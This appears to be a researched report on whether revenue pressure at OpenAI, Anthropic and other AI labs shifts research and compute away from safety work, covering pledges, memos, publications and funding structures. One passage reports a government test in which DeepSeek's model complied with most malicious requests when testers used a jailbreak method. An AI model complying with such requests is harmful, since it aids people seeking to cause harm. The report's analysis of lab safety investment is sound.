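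Anthropic has no legal duty to reach that figure. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must consider more than investors' returns. Shareholders can sue if they think the company misled them about its business, but slow growth alone does not mean that it did.

A fall in the valuation would still make new capital more expensive. Raising $50 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion gives new investors about 3.2% of the company, while raising it at half that valuation gives them about 6.3%. A company that expects to raise money again therefore has a reason to meet investors' expectations, even when it can already pay its bills.

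### How much revenue Anthropic could forgo

Some analysts think Anthropic's finances leave it plenty of room to put other goals before revenue. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable and emphasises that it has spent little of the money it raised. According to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), Anthropic had more cash at the end of June than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

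The cash condition supports this view for the next two years. Anthropic's cash and the money from its listing came to about $249 billion. Its committed payments and other costs for the year starting in October 2026 come to about $89 billion. On these figures, if payments after the first year were spread evenly, Anthropic would not run out of money until late 2028 even if it earned nothing. A six-month delay to one model would cost much less than going without any revenue for that long.

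Chief executive Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans cautiously, basing its commitments on a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. This means it expects revenue to turn out lower only about one time in ten. His statement is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic has signed most of its current commitments since then, and outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the scenario.

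Williams is less confident about the longer term and argues that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. That is harder than paying bills on time, which a company can do with investors' cash. If demand for its products has little room to grow, Anthropic could have trouble meeting its commitments.

How much revenue Anthropic can safely give up depends on how fast it grows. If revenue averaged $100 billion a year through 2030 and other costs stayed flat, Anthropic could give up about a third of that and still meet its current commitments, though it would have almost no cash left at the end of that period.

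Losing the customers who break its rules would be a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic. It estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. At the third-quarter rate, losing all of them would reduce its revenue by $3.4 billion to $4.7 billion a year.

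## Whether the need for revenue moves research toward products

A company with fixed computing bills has a reason to put its chips and researchers on work that sells. The argument that frontier AI companies have done so rests on three claims. The first is that revenue targets change how a company divides its computing power and staff. The second is that this division changes what its researchers study, what they publish and when models come out. The third is that long-range research or safety research gets fewer resources as a result. One claim can be true without the next. For example, a company with a fast-growing supply of chips could move many of them to its products and still give its safety team more than before.

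| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue targets change the allocation of computing and staff | Budgets or instructions that move resources after a missed target or before a share sale | The same allocation in years with and without financial strain |
| Allocation changes topics, publication and release dates | Projects that end, or papers that stop, after a team loses computing | The same change at universities, which have no investors |
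| Long-range or safety work loses | Less computing or fewer staff for such work | A smaller share of a growing total, with the amount still rising |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its computing budget by project. Most of the evidence therefore comes from staff, leaked memos and counts of papers.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised that 20% of the computing power it had secured so far would go to this work over a four-year period. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. Ten months later both had resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25.

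About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got anything close to the promised 20%. Managers also routinely refused its requests for "flex" computing, the extra capacity that researchers can ask for between quarterly budget meetings. The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

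The pledge was vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment. But it clearly covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, OpenAI owed the team 20. If its supply then tripled every year, OpenAI would have had 900 units after two years, and the team's 20 would have been 2.2% of them. The pledge would have taken a large share of OpenAI's computing mainly at the start, and OpenAI abandoned it within the first year.

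When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He had seen the team's requests refused, and five of Kahn's sources backed his account. But he had also led the team that lost the dispute over computing power, and he blamed products without mentioning investors or revenue targets. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work should rely more on rigorous testing of new models. That approach would favour safety research more closely tied to the next release.

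Office politics may also have played a part. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, Altman returned, and the team lost the only leader with enough standing to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. At the time, OpenAI still capped its investors' returns and had not yet signed most of its present computing contracts, so long-term computing bills are a poor explanation for the refusals. The need for chips to serve ChatGPT's users is a better explanation, but nobody has published the figures needed to confirm it.

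More safety researchers left OpenAI that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that nearly half of its AGI safety staff had left by August, according to Fortune (2024). Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both went to Anthropic, where they continued to work on safety.

### ChatGPT and the researchers who left

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's model on independent tests. Two months later, ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT (*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, Irish Times, 2026).

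OpenAI's researchers apply to senior executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that researchers outside language models often got none, or too few to test an idea properly. The teams behind two other products, the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E, also felt neglected. OpenAI's focus on its main product hurt nearly everything else, including some commercial work.

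The report connected three departures with the change:

| Researcher | Field | Reported reason for leaving | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Tworek, vice-president of research | AI reasoning; wanted to study models that keep learning from new data | Leaders refused him more computing and staff | OpenAI's chief scientist thought his approach less promising |
| Andrea Vallone | How ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress | People who knew of her exit said she had an "impossible" task | She joined Anthropic, which also sells a chatbot |
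| Tom Cunningham | Economic effects of AI | He thought OpenAI was favouring work that promoted the company | His complaint was about impartiality, not computing |

Tworek told colleagues he wanted to try "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Cunningham described a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and promotion in a farewell message, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026). Cunningham's case is the most direct evidence that commercial interests affected what OpenAI's researchers could conclude in public, though it is one person's account.

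Researchers also change jobs for reasons unrelated to research policy. In January 2026, several left the start-up Thinking Machines for OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that money best explained those moves.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took "the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both sides could be right if Chen counts work on future language models as long-term research. Neither side gave figures, but the ten employees' statements are good evidence for the narrower claim that research outside language models lost resources.

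The code red was a response to a rival. According to press reports at the time, Altman's memo also postponed work on advertising so that staff could improve the chatbot. Altman was still protecting sales, because OpenAI's revenue depends on ChatGPT keeping its users. But he was doing so over a slightly longer period than a company that wanted cash as quickly as possible, which would have kept its advertising team at work.

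Some investors may care more about OpenAI's users than about its research. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that whether OpenAI has the best model is "the wrong question". She thought its advantage now lay in users' habits.

### Advertising and the revenue memo

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, although Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), by December it had 1.2 billion weekly users, including 100 million paying subscribers, and a spokesperson said the advertising business was growing quickly. More than nine in ten users therefore pay nothing, and advertising is the obvious way to earn money from them.

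Advertising gives OpenAI a new reason to study what keeps people talking, and less reason to publish work on unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they use a chatbot, but advertisers pay for attention, so longer conversations can bring in more revenue. No public evidence yet shows that OpenAI's research has moved in that direction.

The clearest evidence that revenue affects which projects a company pursues is a memo Brockman sent to OpenAI's staff on 3 December 2026. He told them to consider a project's direct effect on revenue before starting it, and wrote that "most projects should be focused on a shorter time horizon, like six months". Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*, relays Bloomberg's report of the memo. The timing fits this argument well, since OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November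 was $50 billion, about 20% below its internal target and almost unchanged in two months. Brockman also gave the planned stock market listing as a reason.

OpenAI's main measure will now be "time-discounted revenue", the present value of the revenue it expects in future. If a project brings in *R* after *t* years and the company discounts the future at a rate *r*, its value today is:

*V* = *R* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

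Suppose one project would earn $100 million in six months and another would earn $150 million in three years. At a discount rate of 10%, they are worth about $95 million and $113 million today, so the slower project ranks higher. At 30%, they are worth about $88 million and $68 million, so the faster one ranks higher. The ranking changes at about 17.6%. A measure of this kind favours short projects only if the company chooses a high rate, and the rate OpenAI uses is not public.

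Research that nobody expects to bring in revenue scores zero on OpenAI's test. This includes much of the work on controlling future AI systems, unless OpenAI counts the sales it saves by preventing accidents. It is unclear whether safety teams must apply the same test as other teams.

Brockman said OpenAI will still keep some long-term investments, such as using AI to develop drugs, and that its most sustained investment will be in keeping its general reasoning models at the frontier. He told staff to welcome pressures that encourage a disciplined business but to "resist those which get in the way of the mission" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). The memo shows what OpenAI's leaders want, but the projects they cancel or refuse over the next few months will be better evidence of its effect.

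In September, Altman had described the company's priorities very differently. He said OpenAI would delay its listing because its mission might require choices that were "not obviously in the interest of our business". Yildirim sees a conflict between this statement and the memo. A private company has more freedom to put safety before sales, but OpenAI appears to be giving up some of that freedom before it lists, to prepare for investors' scrutiny.

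### How much computing still goes to research

Research took most of the computing budget at both OpenAI and Anthropic in the latest years with usable estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other research, with only a small part going to the final training of the models it released. Epoch AI separately estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so research took about 60% of the two combined. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of company projections made near the end of that year.

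The total has since grown so much that these shares may be out of date. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Sacra notes that this figure includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests.

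How much was left for research depends on what it cost Anthropic to serve its customers. In 2025, serving cost about 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, the third quarter's $17.0 billion of revenue would have required $10.2 billion of computing, more than the whole bill, so serving must have become cheaper. The table gives the remainder under three assumptions:

| Cost of serving, per dollar of revenue | Serving customers | Research and everything else | Share left for research and everything else |
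|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $3.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 66% |
| 30 cents | $5.1 billion | $4.8 billion | 48% |
| 40 cents | $6.8 billion | $3.1 billion | 31% |

Research could be using less than a third of Anthropic's computing or nearly two thirds. Even an exact figure wouldn't settle whether the need for revenue moves research toward products, because research computing includes experiments for the next product. A company could use 60% of its computing for research, with almost all of that research going toward a model it plans to sell in six months.

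### What the companies publish

Papers provide evidence of research topics that doesn't depend on unhappy employees, though companies choose what to release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by people at five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, or at six American universities. The researchers used an AI model to help identify 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability. They divided credit for papers written by people from several institutions proportionally.

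Safety and reliability were the subject of 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so by this measure companies with products to sell gave safety slightly more attention than academics did. The companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release.

They wrote much less about what happens once people use the models. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas of risk, such as medicine and misinformation. The percentages below are each group's papers on a topic divided by all its papers on generative AI:

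| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| False answers and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and related behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| All eight areas | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |

Companies published at about twice the universities' rate on false answers and broken code, which customers quickly notice. They published on medicine and misinformation at well under half the universities' rate. One would expect this pattern if commercial interests influence which risks companies study. But universities also devoted only 6% of their papers to the eight areas, so most of the neglect must have other causes. The search would also miss papers that described these risks in different words, and the sample ends before OpenAI introduced advertising.

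*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a smaller and more recent count, used an AI model to sort 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025 and 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 by their titles. Safety's share of the posts rose at OpenAI and fell steadily at Anthropic. These trends don't fit the two companies' reputations, or the idea that OpenAI's product focus must have reduced its safety research.

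Safety's share of a company's posts can fall even as the company publishes more safety research. If it publishes eight safety posts out of ten one year and ten out of twenty the next, the share drops from 80% to 50%. The blog post suggests that Anthropic's product teams may have begun to publish more. It also counts a short announcement and a year's research as one item each, so it is weak evidence of how much effort goes into safety research.

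*Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations, the long-range theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations. The count also includes papers from universities, so pressure from AI companies' investors can't be the whole explanation. The spread of chat models may also have contributed, since very few researchers had one to test in 2020 and they were widely available by 2025.

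Companies have also become less prominent at academic conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that a declining proportion of empirical papers at five AI conferences had an industry author. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded under 2% of AI papers in 2015 and over 11% in 2020, and that the share has since fallen by 14%, to about 9.5%. Researchers cite industry-funded work more than before, so companies may no longer need conferences to reach them.

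Less public evidence exists about release dates. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from several months to days, and people familiar with the tests blamed competition. But Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI did not resist the two delays that the Foundation's safety committee requested.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse a change in version 3.0 of the policy, but still called its safety framework comparatively detailed. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, judged that the leading companies'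 frameworks generally had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in the same month that it dropped the commitment. A promise to stop training could have worried those investors, so the timing is consistent with commercial pressure, but it is also consistent with Anthropic's public position, which concerns its rivals. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down alone. In June, while preparing to go public, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to R&D World.

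Anthropic's finances offer a partial test of the two explanations. The company had much less money in February, but since the November listing it could afford a six-month pause. If it restored the commitment, that would suggest that a shortage of money had mattered. If it keeps the present policy, fear of falling behind is the better explanation.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers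 counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The signatures are evidence of distrust among informed people, but they contain no new information about Anthropic's budget or staff. The signers mainly object that Anthropic is doing too much work on AI that improves itself. That work is ambitious, uncertain research, so their accusation differs from the claim that revenue pushes research towards products. If the accusation is right, the danger at Anthropic comes from its long-range research as much as from its product work.

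### Revenue that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic has refused some business. It asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

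Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was small, worth up to $200 million, or a little more than two days of the company's average revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation could cost it much more if defence contractors also stop using Claude. Anthropic kept its position after the government had punished it, which makes this stronger evidence than a refusal that lost it only the contract.

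Dario Amodei gave another example in February 2026, when he said Anthropic had forgone several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders can't check the figure, and the policy also kept a powerful tool out of its Chinese competitors' home market.

Both decisions concern who may use a finished product. They show that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue for a principle they care about, but they are little evidence of whether a safety researcher at Anthropic can get chips when a product team wants the same ones. Anthropic may also be more cautious in private than in its prospectus. Mowshowitz argues that the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would sound like a normal company.

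### The case that revenue helps research

Defenders of commercial AI laboratories point to the size of the budget. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Even if safety research's share of that spending had fallen from 20% to 2%, its computing budget would have grown from about $87 million to nearly $800 million a year. No donor has offered a safety team close to that amount, and a laboratory without customers could not have raised the rest of the computing budget.

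Research on frontier models also requires frontier models, which are expensive to build. A team that studies how an advanced AI system deceives its users needs a system capable of deception. On this view, a commercial laboratory with a modest safety team should be compared with an independent group that can study only weaker models. A laboratory that left the market to concentrate on safety could end up with only weaker models to study.

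Customers also pay for some kinds of safety. A bank won't give an AI system access to its accounts if the system invents figures or ignores instructions. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research, which trains models to do what people ask, helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products successful. This kind of work helps a company earn revenue and also serves the public's interest in safety.

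Wide use also uncovers failures that laboratory tests miss. A flaw that affects one conversation in a million would probably not appear in 10,000 test conversations, but it would appear about 1,000 times a day among a billion users who each have one conversation a day. Chen argues that this is why releasing products makes OpenAI's science faster and more rigorous. Researchers can also use the products themselves, including coding agents, which improve partly because customers pay for them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of these agents roughly every month.

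The leading companies sell the results of fundamental research. Brockman expects frontier reasoning models to be OpenAI's most important source of revenue over the next two years. A company whose customers switch to whichever model is best cannot neglect research for long. OpenAI reportedly missed its recent targets largely because customers disliked its latest model, GPT-6.2, so weak sales could lead it to invest more in research.

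This case is strong for the total amount of research but weaker for the mix of topics. Customers reward a model that is reliable today, but they have little reason to pay for methods of controlling much more capable systems later. They also have little reason to pay to reduce harms that fall on other people, such as misinformation, or that they enjoy, such as flattery. Companies can also keep what they learn from users' conversations to themselves. Strauss and colleagues found no paper in their sample on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although companies hold the best data on both.

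If the danger from AI grows with the models' abilities, a ninefold increase in the safety budget may still be too little when the total budget has grown more than ninetyfold. Whether the amount spent on safety matters more than its share of the budget depends on how much harder the problem becomes as models improve, and researchers disagree about that.

### Rivalry, secrecy and urgency

Rivalry could produce many of the same decisions without any pressure from investors. A laboratory with unlimited money might still move chips from side projects to build the best model. One former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times about a "cut-throat race" in which companies want to lead every quarter. Rivalry is the simplest explanation for the code red, which came weeks after a competitor's release. It explains Brockman's memo less well, because he told staff to judge projects by their revenue and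 not by whether they would help OpenAI overtake Google or Anthropic.

Companies can keep doing research but publish less of it because of secrecy. The most capable models are now the least transparent, and companies increasingly withhold training code and the size of their datasets, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* lists several reasons why a laboratory might keep even safety research private. Publishing could help competitors, embarrass the company, give dangerous information to criminals or take time that researchers don't have. The first two reasons are at least partly commercial, while the others could apply equally to a government laboratory.

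Belief in fast progress also shortens projects. Brockman justified the six-month horizon by writing that "Two years is an eternity in AI". If he is right, a three-year project may be obsolete before it ends, and a non-profit that shared his view would also prefer shorter projects. The same belief can make long-range safety research look like a poor choice even to people who care a great deal about safety, because the results might come after the systems they were meant to control.

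Some cases are the result of ordinary scientific disagreement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, refused Tworek resources partly because he thought language models were more promising. Any research institute with a limited budget has to turn down able people, and it will sometimes be wrong. Commercial pressure may still affect these judgements, since an executive whose company depends on language models has a reason to find them promising.

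Most of these motives act together at OpenAI and Anthropic, where a better model attracts customers, revenue from customers buys more chips, and both companies expect large advances soon. Laboratories that have rivals but do not need early revenue would be a better test of how the need for revenue affects research. If they also abandon long-range work and publish less, that need is probably not the main cause.

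## Labs funded by a founder, a parent company or patient investors

If outside investors' demand for revenue pushes research towards products, labs without that demand should make different choices. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI groups can draw on advertising profits. Liang Wenfeng and his hedge fund funded the Chinese lab DeepSeek until June 2026. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised billions of dollars from investors who knew it had no plans to sell anything soon.

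The table compares these four with xAI, now part of SpaceX, and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. It describes late 2026, though some evidence on publications is from 2025.

| Laboratory | Who pays | Who can demand results | Products | Published on capability | Published on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet's managers and its two founders | Gemini, across Google's services | A great deal, with delays for some papers | A great deal |
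| Meta | Its advertising business | Mark Zuckerberg | An AI assistant in its apps | Many papers and open models, but a closed main model in 2026 | Some, including a framework for severe risks |
| xAI | SpaceX and its shareholders | Elon Musk | Grok, a chatbot | Some older models, few papers | Little |
| DeepSeek | Liang, joined by outside investors in 2026 | Liang | A free chatbot and paid access to its models | Detailed papers and downloadable models | Little |
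| SSI | Venture investors, Google and Nvidia | Ilya Sutskever runs it; investors' rights are not public | None | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Venture investors and Nvidia | Murati, who reportedly has the deciding board vote | A paid tool for adapting models, and its own model | Research posts and software | Little |

### Google DeepMind and its parent

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, for a reported £400 million in 2014, and for years paid for research that had no obvious customers. In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent company waived £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The money supported AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind published the method and its code in 2021, and two of its researchers shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024.

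The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for more independence and had proposed a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. It owned DeepMind and covered its losses, so the founders had little to bargain with except the threat that researchers would leave.

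In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and the combined lab focused on the Gemini models. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former researchers said it had also become harder to publish results that made Gemini look worse than its rivals.

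Google DeepMind still publishes a lot of safety research. In the month of that report, it released a long paper on the technical side of making AGI safe. But it had also recently made Gemini 2.5 Pro available, about three weeks before publishing the model card, which describes the model's tests and risks.

Google DeepMind had no new investors to satisfy, so rivalry and Alphabet's interest in protecting its search business from chatbots better explain the timing of these changes. Public shareholders may have added some pressure. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot made a mistake in an advertisement. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of Alphabet's votes, so other shareholders could not have forced the merger, but managers would have found a fall of that size hard to ignore.

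### Founders whom shareholders cannot outvote

Zuckerberg has roughly 13% of Meta's shares but about 61% of the votes, and he has used those votes to defend long-term spending on Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. The division lost about $77 billion between 2021 and 2025. In October 2022, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter publicly urged Meta to cap this spending at $5 billion a year. Meta's shares fell by almost two thirds that year. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs, but Reality Labs' annual loss then grew from $13.7 billion to $16.1 billion.

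So Zuckerberg could have paid for open-ended AI research for as long as he wanted. Meta funded it for about a decade through FAIR, a research group that the computer scientist Yann LeCun set up in 2013. FAIR published its work freely and gave away software that much of the field still uses. In January 2024, Zuckerberg moved FAIR closer to the group building AI products. After the Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, he created Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company whose chief executive came to lead the new organisation. That October, Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR.

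LeCun left soon afterwards. He doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence and wanted to study systems that learn how the physical world works. His start-up, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion from private investors in March 2026 for this long-term research, which he preferred to pursue outside a highly profitable company.

Meta has become less open as well. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the new organisation's first model, as a closed model. Zuckerberg had written the previous summer that the risks of superintelligence meant Meta would need to be more careful about what it gave away. He may have been sincere, but keeping a model closed also stops competitors from using it. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose the advertisements they see.

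Meta is the clearest example of a company moving its research towards products without outside investors insisting on it. Zuckerberg reorganised FAIR after Meta's models fell behind, and no shareholder could have forced him to do so.

xAI is a poor test of funding, because it raised money from outside investors only weeks before SpaceX bought it, but it shows what a controlling founder can ask for. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Musk had pressed staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. The newspaper also reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. An advertiser might want the same measure of attention, yet here the demand came from the owner.

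Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC later found in state records that the company had given up that status by May 2024. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card the following month.

Musk controls SpaceX, but he has not reserved its computers for research either. The company agreed to rent some of them to Anthropic. It may have had more than its researchers could use, but Musk chose the rental income over keeping them for his own laboratory.

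### DeepSeek before and after outside money

For its first three years, DeepSeek came closest to being a lab without investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Liang controlled nearly all of it and had refused outside money for years. In a 2024 interview, he said that DeepSeek priced its models slightly above cost, and that its difficulty was getting advanced chips, not money. In January 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model, with a detailed paper, and let anyone download the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

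This is roughly what one would expect from a laboratory without revenue targets, but openness also made a little-known company famous, attracted researchers and weakened American rivals that charged for similar models. So a founder interested only in eventual profit might have done the same.

DeepSeek's freedom did not produce much published safety work. It added safety information to its R1 paper in response to reviewers before *Nature* published it in September 2025. That month, an American government centre for testing AI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival, but the gap is very large.

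In June 2026, DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, worth more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). It reportedly sought the money because Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" it (The Information, 2026). Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan himself. In May, he had told investors that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else, according to a source quoted in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

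The terms gave Liang unusual protection. Investors put their money into a partnership he managed, with no votes and no right to sell for five years, according to a report relayed by The Standard. The exception was a national AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights, but its 980 million yuan was only about 2% of the round. Investors probably accepted these terms because so many wanted to take part. Fortune noted that the reported valuation had doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion within three weeks that spring, and the round closed at more than $50 billion.

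A second round in the autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). DeepSeek had doubled its target partway through because Nvidia's best chips were becoming more expensive and it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended, according to 财经网's *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). State-owned investors supplied 27% of the money. The two rounds together raised about 156 billion yuan, mostly from investors other than Liang, who put in 20 billion, or about 13%.

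Liang's control has barely changed. The 31 investors in the second round hold 17.265% of DeepSeek through another partnership and again have no votes (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). A company that Liang almost wholly owns kept 0.0001% of that partnership, a stake worth about 105,500 yuan ($16,000) at the round's price. That company is presumably the managing partner, which can run a limited partnership however little money it has put in.

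Investors without votes still expect a return. If they want to double their money in five years, DeepSeek's valuation must rise from 615.5 billion yuan to about 1.23 trillion. If the company were valued at 25 times its annual profit, it would need to earn about 49 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) a year. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that attention has turned to whether the company can deliver commercial results to match its technology. DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a stock market listing in Shanghai, according to a person who confirmed the news to the paper 郑 cites. A listing would let investors sell their shares and let the public see a daily price for the company.

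### Start-ups that put research first

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company promised to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and said its business model kept safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in 2025 at $32 billion. Greenoaks led the second round with $500 million. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that investors had seen little of the company's research.

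SSI kept the first part of its promise for more than two years. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no product or revenue in July 2026. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that SSI could do more serious research than its budget suggested, because larger companies use much of their computing to serve customers and many of their staff work on product features. He also gave two reasons, both unrelated to revenue, why he might release something earlier than planned. Superintelligence could take longer than expected, or people could need to see powerful AI in use.

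The next stage of SSI's research needs far more money. In July 2026, Nvidia made what SSI called a "substantial" investment, and SSI expects this investment to increase its computing tenfold within a year. Suppose SSI had been spending $50 million a year on staff and $200 million on computing. At that rate, its first $3 billion would have lasted 12 years, but with ten times the computing at the same unit price, it would last about a year and a half.

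Nvidia also asked to see more than the earlier backers had. NVIDIA (2026) announced that the chip supplier had invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. SSI needed only a promising result to get the money that lets it grow, which is a much looser condition than a sales target. But an investor who can inspect the research can also decline to pay for the next stage.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts Nvidia's investment in SSI at about $5 billion, a figure neither company has confirmed. It also describes some investors as pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, but names no source for this. In late August, one investor, Gavin Baker of Atreides, said SSI would release its first language model within days. By early December there was still no public sign of a release, so if investors were pressing for a product,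 Sutskever had been able to make them wait.

Murati's Thinking Machines Lab started with similar advantages but moved to products much sooner. It raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, months after it was founded. According to press reports, Murati's board vote outweighed those of all the other directors combined. Even so, in October 2025 the lab introduced Tinker, a paid tool that lets customers adapt existing models. Its researchers also publish technical findings and code.

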